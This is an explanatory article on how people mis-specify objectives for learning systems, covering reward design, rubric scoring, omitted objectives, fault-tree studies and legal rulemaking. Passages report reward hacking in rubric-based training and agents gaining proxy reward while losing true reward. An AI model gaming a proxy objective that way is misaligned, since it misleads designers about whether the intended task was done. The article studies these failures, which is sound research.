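# Systematic human errors in writing objectives for learning systems

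## What does a person do when writing an objective, and what counts as a systematic error?

A learning system needs an objective, and usually a person has to write it. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, the person writes a rule that scores the program's behaviour, and training favours behaviour with higher scores. For language models, the person often writes a list of criteria for a good answer instead. The *designer* is the person who writes the rule or criteria. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not they could state it in full. The *proxy objective* is the written rule or criteria on which the system trains.

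A written objective can differ from what the designer wants even in ordinary tasks. Suppose a designer wants a household robot to fetch coffee from the kitchen quickly. A ten-step route brushes past a vase in the hall, and an eighteen-step route keeps clear of it. The designer would gladly wait eight more steps to protect the vase. But they think only of speed when writing the objective, so it leaves out the vase.

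### Rewards, returns and rubrics

A *reward function* gives a number to each situation or action: here, say, +30 for handing over the coffee and −1 for every step. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

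where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. An errand that ends allows $\gamma = 1$, and the return is then a plain sum: 30 − 10 = 20 for the short route and 30 − 18 = 12 for the long one. The robot brushes past the vase.

The discount factor is part of the objective, even though it looks like a technical setting. Without the step cost and with $\gamma = 1$, both routes earn 30, so the robot has no reason to hurry. Sutton and Barto give readers the same puzzle, in which a robot earns +1 for escaping a maze but never gets better at escaping. With $\gamma = 0.95$, coffee on the tenth step is worth 18.9 and coffee on the eighteenth is worth 12.5, so the robot again has a reason to hurry, even though the reward function doesn't mention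 speed.

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria by which a grader, often a language model, scores an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the score in its simplest form, a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ the response, $c_k$ a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the grader's score on that criterion. For example, a grader might score recordings of the robot, awarding 5 points for delivering the coffee, 3 for arriving within twelve steps and −2 for brushing past the vase. The short route scores 6 and the long one 5. The designer remembered the vase but made the penalty for brushing past it smaller than the bonus for arriving within twelve steps, so the robot still takes the short route.

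Many systems rescale the sum. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the grader answers yes or no on each criterion, an avoided fault earns credit, and the sum is divided by the total weight, which gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the two routes. Rescaling keeps the routes in the same order. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), its purpose is to make scores comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tries giving the grader the whole list and asking for one overall number, so the grader weighs the criteria and the designer doesn't have to tune the weights.

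### The stages of writing an objective

The designer's work has a rough order: recall what matters, weigh it, put it into a formal language, watch the result, revise.

Even a small task requires a designer to remember several objectives. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a user study in which people taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee across a table, the researchers listed four: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. The researchers gave participants this list, but a designer working alone has to come up with it, and any item that doesn't come to mind will be missing from the proxy objective. The result can still look like success. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, found that underspecified constraints lowered task completion by only 2.1 percentage points but lowered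 compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points.

To weigh features, a designer chooses a number for each. Participants in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) tuned weights on four features of a robot arm's path, including its distance from a person's head and from a vase, and could then simulate the path that their weights produced. Choosing a weight is difficult because it matters only relative to the others. In the coffee errand, with a penalty of 5 for brushing past the vase, the short route still scores higher, 15 to 12. The robot goes around the vase only if the penalty exceeds 8. That threshold depends on the lengths of the two routes, not on how much the designer cares about the vase, and would be different in a larger house.

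A person can lose details when turning a wish into text, and again when turning the text into code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses a cube-lifting robot as an illustration in its table of terms. The task objective is to hold the cube at a target height for two seconds, but the task description, "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker," omits the two seconds.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the result they want and never the means, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may do so and still lose the game. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers seldom follow this advice, since a system rewarded only for success may find too little to learn from. Designers therefore add hints to the reward function, train the system, look at how it behaves and adjust the function.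 Of the 24 expert practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by this kind of trial and error, which researchers jokingly call "graduate student descent".

A person who revises an objective after watching the system's behavior can fix only the problems they notice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines several automatically designed rewards, including one that trained a simulated care robot to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, a force that is enough to cause severe pain but is hard to see on a video.

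### Misspecified, underspecified, overspecified

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines these terms exactly for two formal languages, reward functions and goals. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and a planner reaches it by the shortest sequence of actions. Let $D$ be the domain (the home, the possible actions and their effects), $O$ the written objective, and $\tau$ the target trace, the sequence of situations and actions the designer wants to see.

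- $O$ is correctly specified for $\tau$ if some optimal solution of the problem $\langle D, O \rangle$ produces $\tau$. Otherwise it is *misspecified*. Example: +30 for delivery and −1 per step, when the designer wants the long route.
- $O$ is *underspecified* if other optimal solutions produce traces different from $\tau$. Example: the designer adds −12 for brushing past the vase, but a second eighteen-step route also avoids the vase and crosses a wet floor.
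- $O$ is *overspecified* if it is not underspecified and a smaller correct objective exists that is not underspecified either. Example: in a home with no vase and a self-closing kitchen door, the goal "coffee in the living room and kitchen door shut", since the first fact alone yields the same short route.

In the last definition, size is the number of facts in a goal, or the number of fact-action pairs that a reward function gives a nonzero value.

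The definitions are stricter in some places than everyday usage and looser in others. Any second optimal trace makes an objective underspecified, even a harmless one. Meanwhile a reward of zero everywhere counts as correct for every possible behaviour, because it makes all policies optimal. Rani and colleagues use exactly this reward to prove that reward functions can cover behaviour which no goal can, such as a detour, which is never the shortest plan. An overspecified objective, for its part, does no harm in the home for which the designer wrote it. The trouble starts in a home where the door does not close by itself and the robot has to go back and shut it. (Their user study, in which people without AI training handled rewards about as well as goals, used small and fully predictable settings of this kind.)

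### Failures that are not the designer's

A robot may brush past the vase even when its objective is well written. The learning algorithm may have failed to find the best policy, or a grader may have misapplied a sound rubric.

Jueng (2026) built a clear example of the first confusion in *Q-Learning Lab*. A simulated agent crosses a five-by-five grid towards a goal worth +10, with pits on the way that end the run and are normally worth −10. When a pit is worth +5 instead, the agent learns to head for a pit in all ten training runs. The same happens at +20, but the causes are opposite. The grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, and at +5 that policy still goes to the goal, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. In that case, the agent fell into the nearby pit so early and so often that it rarely discovered the goal. The pit becomes the best choice only above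 a value of 7.774, so at +20 the agent was optimising correctly and the written reward was at fault. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as a faulty reward.

By the definitions above, the +5 objective is correctly specified, which is a little uncomfortable. No sensible designer means to reward a robot for falling into pits, and the strange value clearly helped the learner go wrong, so a designer's mistake and an optimiser's failure can occur together.

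We can rarely compute the best policy for a real task, but we can test what each explanation of a failure predicts. *FARL* (2026), an automated system for designing training set-ups, gives the example of a robot that touches an object but rarely moves it to its target. If the cause is a reward for approach but not for keeping contact, a new reward should make the robot hold on longer. If the cause is that the robot's observations make the target hard to locate, better observations should produce more movement towards it. Stronger optimisation also helps, to some extent, to distinguish a designer's error from an optimiser's failure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often earned higher proxy reward and lower true reward than weaker ones. More training should therefore reduce an optimiser's failure but may well make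 a designer's error worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested graders in two steps. They trained a language model on medical and science questions while another model graded its answers by rubric. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same answers by the same rubrics, so any disagreement had to come from the grading. With a weak grader on the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria (by weight) early in training and 65% later. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

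Next they took the strong grader's medical run and had the panel compare the trained model with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. This reversal suggests that the rubric is at fault. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the judges are language models too and may share blind spots. Software also generated the training rubrics, so the numbers illustrate how the test works but don't measure human habits.

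### Random and systematic error

When the designer is at fault, it matters whether the error has a direction. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, and its average is generally assumed to be zero. The distinction also applies to people's reports about themselves. According to the US Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, systematic error in what people report eating departs from the truth in one direction, and asking again does not reduce it.

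In the vase example, the right penalty might be 12, with any penalty above 8 making the robot go around the vase. If designers make only random errors, and their penalties follow a bell curve around 12 with a standard deviation of 2, about 2% of them will write a penalty below 8. Averaging the penalties of 100 independent designers removes even that risk, because the average has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

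Now suppose that all of them also lean low by 5. Their numbers scatter around 7. A single designer still has a 31% chance of writing more than 8 by luck. The average of 100 designers has practically none: it sits very close to 7, and the robot brushes past the vase. For $n$ designers with lean $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = 25 + \frac{4}{n}$$

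which falls from 29 for one designer to 25.04 for a hundred. Averaging removed the scatter, and with it the lucky exceptions.

Whether an error is systematic depends on whether we compare objectives written by one person or by many people. If a designer forgets about wet floors every time, the error is systematic for that designer, but if other people forget other things, it is random variation across the population. A system for one household could learn the designer's personal habit, but a general method needs errors that people share.

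The distinction between systematic and random error also depends largely on what we know, according to a teaching page from Iowa State University, because nobody can see a pattern in errors without some idea of the true value. User studies often provide that by telling participants what to aim for. Rani and colleagues showed them a video of the target behaviour, and Booth and colleagues gave them a performance measure. This makes errors in weighing and formalising easy to score, but participants no longer have to remember what matters, so such studies reveal little about what people forget.

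If an error is predictable, one can correct for it, as JCGM notes of measuring instruments. *Reward inference*, the estimation of an intended objective from what a person does, chooses or writes, can use the same idea. For example, inverse reward design treats a written reward function as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. Such a method needs a *designer model*, which is an assumption, stated as probabilities, about what a person would write given what they want. If that model assumes that people write penalties 5 too low, a written penalty of 7 is evidence that the intended penalty is 12, and the robot goes around the vase.

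The correction has to be roughly the right size. On average, adding 5 brings the estimate closer to the truth only if designers write penalties more than 2.5 too low. If designers make no systematic error, it introduces an error of 5. Omissions are harder to correct. A designer who forgot the vase wrote no penalty to adjust, so the method has to allow for the possibility that something matters even though nobody mentioned it.

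## What do people leave out when they say what they want?

To allow for things a designer forgot, a reward-inference method needs an estimate of how often people forget. The best measurements come from decision research unrelated to AI. Researchers ask people to write down, on a blank page, everything they want from one of their own decisions. This resembles the recall stage of writing an objective, when the designer of the coffee robot has to think of the vase unprompted.

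### About half the objectives

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 84 MBA students to imagine that they were choosing a business school. Each student went through the same steps:

1. List every objective relevant to the choice.
2. Read a master list of 28 possible objectives, from geographic location to personal growth, and tick the relevant ones.
3. Match the items on their own list to the ticked ones.
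4. Rank the ten most important.

A ticked objective counted as self-generated if the student could match it to something they had written, and as recognised if they could not. One written item could match several ticked ones, so a student who had written a general objective could get credit for the specific ones it covered.

The 62 students who correctly filled in the forms ticked an average of 13.6 objectives. They had generated 6.0 of these themselves and only recognised the other 7.6. 71% had failed to generate at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had failed to generate the most important one. Students missed a smaller share of their top five (1.4 objectives, or 28%) than of everything they ticked (56%).

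The students made those rankings minutes after seeing which objectives they had missed, so some might have favoured the objectives they had thought of themselves, and others the ones they had missed. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students therefore picked their top ten the same day but ranked them by e-mail about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. This time 35% had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

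The third study dealt with lack of time. Its 28 students were choosing a summer internship in real life. They had a week to think, encouragement to consult other people, and a reminder halfway through. They still missed as much as the others:

| Decision | People | Ticked as relevant | Self-generated | Only recognised | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
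| Executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

Bond and colleagues considered whether the students left out objectives because they were lazy. They argue that lazy students would have listed few objectives and then recognised many, and they found no such pattern in the first study (the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.18). This is a weak test, because a student with more objectives overall will tend both to list more and to miss more. The internship study is better evidence against laziness.

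### Does the master list create the objectives?

The students may not have had the missing objectives to begin with. Perhaps they ticked extra items to look thorough, or started wanting some of them only when they read the list.

The importance ratings in the internship study are fairly good evidence against the first suspicion. About five days after ticking items on the master list, students rated each of their objectives from 1 to 9. Those they had generated averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8. Bond and colleagues also had them rate two other items for comparison. Mentoring other employees, which was on neither the master list nor any student's own list, averaged 2.9. Improving communication skills, which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7. So students were not calling everything important, and they still considered the objectives they had ticked important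 days later.

The ratings are weaker evidence against the second suspicion. Most students had not ticked communication skills, and none could have ticked mentoring, so the comparison is largely between things students had endorsed and things they had not. A wish that a student formed while reading the list could also have scored 6.8.

This may not matter much to a designer. Someone who has never thought about the vase will still mind if the robot breaks it, so the intended objective includes keeping the vase intact either way.

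The figure of one half depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list, for example, had separate entries for enhancing one's résumé, becoming more attractive for full-time offers, and working at a well-recognised company. Students were also generous in their matching, and one matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making networking contacts. Bond and colleagues therefore think the true share missed is higher than they report.

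There is also reason to think the share of *harmful* omissions is lower, because the count includes means as well as ends. For a student who studies only to earn more, knowledge is a means to a higher salary, so a list that mentions salary loses little by leaving out knowledge. Sutton and Barto advise reward designers to leave out means on purpose. Bond and colleagues did not separate means from ends, since one person's means can be another's end, and they have no direct evidence that the omissions made anyone's decision worse.

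### Do people forget the same things?

The student studies measure how much people forget, but to build a general designer model we also need to know whether different people forget the same things. Bond and colleagues' company case provides some evidence on this.

In the mid-1990s the disc-drive maker Seagate was merging about a dozen acquired firms into one software company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each to find out what the new company should aim for. He let them talk freely, then asked about areas they had said little about, such as customers, shareholders and society, and afterwards sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14.2 of them, or 36%. The longest individual list had 23 and the shortest had 8.

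Bond and colleagues say the executives "later recognized as relevant" the 39 objectives. That wording is a little strong, because the executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, which is easier than each of them ticking every item in private.

All 12 executives named an objective related to building the best software organisation, but only six named any related to customer value and only one named any related to society. The list had five specific customer objectives, such as reducing customers' costs, and no more than three executives named any one of them, compared with an average of 4.4 across all 39 objectives. These executives seem to have thought first of their own organisation and much less of the people outside it, even with an interviewer asking about them.

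Reward designers may have the same habit, because the vase, the wet floor and the bystander are all outside the task in much the same way, but evidence from one company in the 1990s can't show whether they do. The executives may also have left out customers and society because they considered them less relevant, rather than because they forgot them.

### Narrow thinking and shallow thinking

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) proposes two reasons why people leave out objectives. They may think too narrowly, so whole categories of objectives never occur to them, or too shallowly, so they stop before exhausting the categories they did consider.

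A model of the designer would treat narrow and shallow thinking differently. Narrow thinking produces clusters of omissions, so a designer who forgot the vase probably forgot the rug and the cat too. If the thinking is shallow, the omissions may be scattered, and forgetting the vase tells us little about whether the designer also forgot the cat.

Bond and colleagues first asked students to list what they wanted in a poster for their room, tick objectives on a list of 36, and then explain why they had missed some. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly, 36% described thinking too shallowly, and only 5% described listing objectives as unnecessary. However, people are often poor judges of why they overlooked something, and the researchers had told the students in the question itself that missing many objectives was common.

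The second piece of evidence was a reanalysis of the 2008 data. The researchers sorted each master list into four categories, then ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had generated in them. They reasoned that if categories played no role in memory, students would generate the same proportion of their ticked objectives in each. Under that assumption, students in the first study would have averaged 1.84 objectives in their fullest category and 1.36 in their emptiest. They actually averaged 2.60 and 0.58, which Bond and colleagues took as a strong sign of narrow thinking.

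Narrow thinking may well be real, but this comparison doesn't demonstrate it, because chance alone can produce gaps as large as those observed. Suppose a student ticks twelve objectives, three in each of four categories, and six of the twelve come to mind at random. The expected number in any given category is 1.5. But the fullest and emptiest categories are chosen after seeing the result, so their expected numbers are 2.36 and 0.64, each 0.86 from the prediction. The gaps in the data were 0.76 and 0.78.

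The evidence for shallow thinking is stronger and comes from an experiment with 295 MBA students. The students listed their objectives for an internship and then had a chance to add more. Only 20% of those who were just asked to review their lists added anything. Among students who first read that people typically miss more than half of their important objectives, 88% did, and they added 2.8 objectives on average. Giving students category headings as well raised the average to 3.6, but that difference could be due to chance. Across the experiment, students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones. They could therefore think of many of the important objectives they had missed, but had stopped looking for them.

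### An incomplete list can look complete

Eighty percent of the students who reviewed their lists added nothing, presumably because the lists looked finished to them. Older experiments measured how badly people judge whether a list is complete.

These experiments used fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) tested how much estimates of failure depend on the way the tree presents the problem. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the method and gives some of the numbers.

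Some college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing, and their instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch had caused.

Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of every 100 failures to "other" and 39 to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief combined. If students whose tree lacked those three branches had noticed the gap, they would have put 46.8 under "other", but they put only about twice the original 7.8 there. They assigned roughly 31 of the 39 missing failures to the branches they could still see.

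Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics surely knew that ignition systems fail, but they didn't think of it when they looked at a diagram that omitted the ignition branch.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates of "other". The availability explanation is that people don't think of causes the tree doesn't show. The ambiguity explanation is that branches have unclear boundaries, so people who think of a missing cause may assign it to a remaining branch. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To distinguish between these explanations, they varied the cover story's credibility and separately observed which causes people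 could generate.

In a second study by Fischhoff and colleagues, people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely than people who saw the full one. If they had only assigned the missing causes to other branches, this total should have stayed the same. They seem not to have considered at least some of the causes.

The three explanations apply differently to designers. Credibility should matter little when designers reread a reward function they wrote themselves, because there is no outside expert to trust. Availability would still apply, and ambiguity might too, since a designer who included a term for "safe driving" may feel that it covers the cyclist. If so, designers' own judgments of how complete their objective is would give a reward-inference method little useful information, and would probably be too optimistic.

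### Unstated requirements in prompts

A reward function gives zero value to anything it doesn't mention, such as a vase. A prompt, the written instruction to a language model, works differently because the model fills any gaps with its default behaviour. Leaving something out of a prompt can therefore be harmless, or even sensible.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines these gaps from the perspective of developers who build products on language models. Developers usually start with a short prompt, watch for bad outputs and add instructions, much as Booth and colleagues' practitioners did with rewards. Yang and colleagues argue that this process easily overlooks three kinds of requirement, which they illustrate with a travel assistant. Some requirements apply only under certain conditions, such as mentioning visas for trips abroad. Others matter greatly but are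 rarely violated, such as not suggesting dangerous activities. Violations of the third kind are hard to notice, such as an itinerary whose sights are too far apart.

They then measured how often models met requirements that a prompt left out. They assembled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks and wrote prompts that stated ten at a time. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format. The models did worst on conditional requirements, at 22.9%, and these are among the kinds that developers are likely to overlook.

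People also seem to write down requirements that models would meet anyway. Of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from developers' existing prompts, the models met 65.2% without being told. Some of those instructions may still be worth including, because a model's default behavior can change. When a model was updated, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. But long lists of requirements were followed less reliably. The models followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time, while GPT-4o, given 19 at once, followed them 85.0% of the time.

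All of these results come from testing models. Yang and colleagues did no user study, and a language model drafted many of the requirements before human annotators chose among them. The experiment measures how much harm an omission does, but not how often people leave things out.

For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They selected conversations in which the researcher had rephrased the question after seeing an answer, and compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs (87%), the last version contained information missing from the first. The added information was most often the scope of the question, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), followed by precise terminology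 (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

We can't read the 87% as a rate of omission. Wen and colleagues chose these conversations because the person had rephrased the question, so people who were satisfied the first time don't appear. Some of the additions, especially technical terms, may also be things the researcher learned from the first answer rather than things they had left out of the question.

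Wen and colleagues measured the effect of missing details by taking complete questions from three benchmarks and removing one kind of detail at a time or making it vaguer. For example, they changed "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "non-aspirin pain relievers" in a question about strokes. Three agents answered both versions, and a grader scored both answers against the needs in the complete question. Scores fell significantly for most agents and benchmarks when the question lacked the scope or the exact terms, but usually fell little when it lacked a preference.

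The person asking would have had trouble noticing the loss. Citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so the reports looked just as sound even though they answered a somewhat different question. Most often the agents gave no sign of noticing anything missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. A designer who revises only after seeing something wrong would probably have accepted many of these reports.

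### Recall and recognition

When Bond and colleagues asked students to list their objectives on a blank page, the students left out about half of them, but they recognized the missing ones when they saw them in print. The omission rate therefore depends on the task as much as on the person. It applies to a designer who starts from an empty file, but one who fills in weights on a form that already lists the vase may not forget it.

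User studies that give participants the relevant features, such as those with the coffee mug and the robot arm, can't measure how often people leave features out when they write an objective from scratch.

Showing people only part of the list, however, may make them miss more of the rest, as the fault trees suggest. In one of the 2010 experiments, students who saw four sample objectives before they started later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, against 7.9 for students who saw none. A form that lists four features might likewise make a fifth harder to think of.

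The way a designer worked should therefore change how a method interprets silence. Let $p$ be the probability, before reading the objective, that some feature matters to the designer, and $m$ the probability that they leave out a feature that does matter. If designers never mention features they don't care about, then

$$P(\text{matters} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1 - p)}$$

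If a feature has a prior probability of $p = 0.5$ of mattering, and people miss 56% of the features that matter, as students did in the first study, then a feature nobody mentioned still has a 36% chance of mattering. For features as important as a student's top five, where the miss rate was 28%, the chance is 22%. If the designer saw the feature on the screen and overlooks such features only 5% of the time, the chance is 5%.

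That last miss rate is an assumption, because Bond and colleagues count an objective as relevant only if the person ticks it on the master list. Their procedure therefore can't detect an objective that someone cares about but overlooks on the list.

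## Which cases and criteria get too much weight?

A designer who remembers to include the vase in the objective still has to choose a penalty for breaking it. The right penalty depends on what the robot will encounter in the home and how much the vase matters compared with everything else in the objective. People make systematic errors about both. They give too much influence to cases they have seen or can easily recall, and the weights they choose depend on how the criteria are laid out.

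### Cases that come to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. It works well when common things are the easiest to remember, but it misleads people when an example is memorable for another reason, such as being recent or dramatic.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for this effect in judgments about death. They gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. For each pair, participants chose the cause that was more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year, and estimated how many times more likely it was. They generally chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but there were some striking exceptions:

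| More common cause | Less common cause | True ratio | Students correct | League members correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Asthma | Tornado | 21 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |

The students' average estimate was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. In fact, strokes killed 85% more.

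Students did better when Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of occupations and pairs of English words. The correlation between judged and true ratios, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.69 for deaths, 0.81 for occupations and 0.90 for words. This is probably partly because we encounter words constantly and in roughly their true proportions, whereas most of what we know about deaths comes from other people. Newspapers give a skewed picture of deaths. In a comparison described by Slovic and colleagues, two American papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people.

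Later evidence only weakly supports the idea that newspapers distorted people's judgments. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies that asked people in Germany and Switzerland about the same causes of death. Media coverage overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American participants of the 1970s overestimated dramatic deaths relative to undramatic ones. In each of the later studies, the data favoured the absence of this effect over its presence by a factor of more than four. Across the three studies, the best predictor of people's judgments was how many cases they could recall among people they knew.

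So people seem to rely on first-hand cases and to discount at least some of what they read. Designers may likewise give too much weight to the test runs they have watched, since those are first-hand cases. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these studies wrote an objective.

### Rules written from a single case

Legal scholars have discussed a situation much closer to the designer's. In common-law countries, judges make general rules while deciding particular disputes. Lawyers have traditionally considered this a strength, because a real dispute shows what a rule would do in practice. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that it may be a weakness. The argument has five steps:

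1. A rule is general, so it will govern many future cases as well as the present one.
2. To write a good rule, a person has to estimate what those future cases will be like.
3. With one case in view, people tend to assume that the others resemble it. It comes to mind most easily, they start from it when they imagine other cases, and its striking features make them look for the same features elsewhere.
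4. A judge also has to decide the present case, and will want a rule that gives the right result there.
5. If the present case is unusual, the rule will suit it and decide many later cases badly.

*Anchoring* means starting from one example and staying too close to it. In another of their experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues told some students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and told others that electrocution killed 1,000, then asked both groups to estimate the deaths from other causes. Both figures were about right, yet the students given the larger one made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Warnings may not help much. When the researchers told participants about the sources of bias and asked them to avoid those biases, the participants couldn't.

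Schauer illustrates the argument with *Kumho Tire*, a 1999 US Supreme Court decision about which expert testimony courts should allow. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on a manufacturing defect, although the tyre was bald and its owner had repaired it badly several times. According to Schauer, the Court wrote a rule suited to bogus experts without serious data on how common they are.

Single cases can also mislead people who are revising a rule. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time may be very good, but a court mostly sees the other 1% and may therefore replace the rule with a worse one. Designers who revisit a reward function only after a bad run see a similarly skewed sample, as do people who write grading criteria after reading a few bad answers.

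One objection is that a real case also provides information that someone writing in the abstract would lack. Schauer replies that the psychological experiments already account for this, since people learn something about hurricanes from last week's hurricane and still misjudge the risk. This reply seems incomplete. The causes-of-death experiments compare people's judgments with official statistics. They show that people who rely on remembered cases make errors, but they don't show that people with no cases to rely on would make fewer.

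This objection requires comparing courts with legislatures, as Rachlinski (2006) does in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*. Legislators can write a law without considering a particular dispute, and they often fail to foresee where it will apply. The US alternative minimum tax, for example, was aimed at a few wealthy people who used elaborate schemes to avoid tax, but by 2000 the government's auditors expected it to reach as many as 17 million taxpayers within a decade. Rachlinski concludes that neither method is better in general. Courts see individuals in detail but can miss the wider pattern that legislatures see, and legislatures can miss important differences between individuals.

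A designer resembles a legislator when writing a reward function before the robot has moved, and a judge when adjusting it after watching the robot in one kitchen.

Rachlinski also describes an experiment by Holyoak and Simon that comes close to testing Schauer's claim. Participants decided whether a defendant was liable for posting defamatory material on the internet, which depended partly on whether an internet bulletin board is like a newspaper. Some participants read favourable evidence about the defendant's character, and others read unfavourable evidence. Those who read the favourable evidence were more inclined to side with the defendant, and they also adjusted their view of the newspaper comparison to match. Evidence about one person had changed their opinion on a general question that would matter in later cases.

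Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts that single cases distort judgment but argues that courts have some protection because judges look up earlier decisions before making a new one. A judge who is tempted to abandon a rule because it gives a bad result in the current case will usually find at least one earlier case in which it worked well. Searching for analogies also leads judges to consider more cases, even if the analogies themselves prove nothing. Sherwin offers this as analysis and says, "I have no data".

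If Sherwin is right, designers could protect themselves by keeping old test situations and trying every new version of the objective on them. A designer working alone lacks two safeguards that Rachlinski says judges have. Higher courts can correct a bad rule, and courts in other places may find a better answer to the same question.

Experiments best support the third step of Schauer's argument, that people misjudge what other cases are like. None of these experiments had people write a rule. The claim that such misjudgments lead to bad rules rests on reasoning and on a set of court decisions chosen as illustrations. Schauer calls these decisions an "existence theorem", meaning they show the distortion can happen, and admits that the same bias may have affected the choice of examples. Schauer also suggests that the distortion is frequent, but a few chosen cases can't establish that.

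Looking at one case at a time can also distort the size of a penalty. In a study by Sunstein and colleagues that Rachlinski describes, people set punitive damages for an outrageous fraud, for a serious injury caused by a company's misconduct, or for both. People who saw only the fraud awarded more than people who saw only the injury, but those who saw both awarded more for the injury. The researchers think people compare a fraud with other frauds, and an injury with other injuries, until they see the two side by side. A designer who adds penalties one by one, as faults turn up, might likewise compare a spill with other spills and a broken vase with other breakages, and so set a larger penalty for the spill than for the vase.

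### How extra detail adds weight

Decision analysts help people and organisations make difficult choices. They score each option on several *attributes* and combine the scores in a weighted sum, as in a simple rubric, regularly asking their clients for the weights. They often arrange the attributes in a *value tree*, in which a few broad objectives branch into more specific attributes.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether the amount of detail in a tree of objectives changes the weights people give. All of their trees had three objectives, but the number of attributes under them varied from three to six. Participants gave an objective significantly more total weight when it was divided into more attributes. This *splitting effect* appeared with several ways of asking for weights,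 though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers worked out the weights from people's ratings of whole options. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in fault trees, where people considered a cause of failure more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

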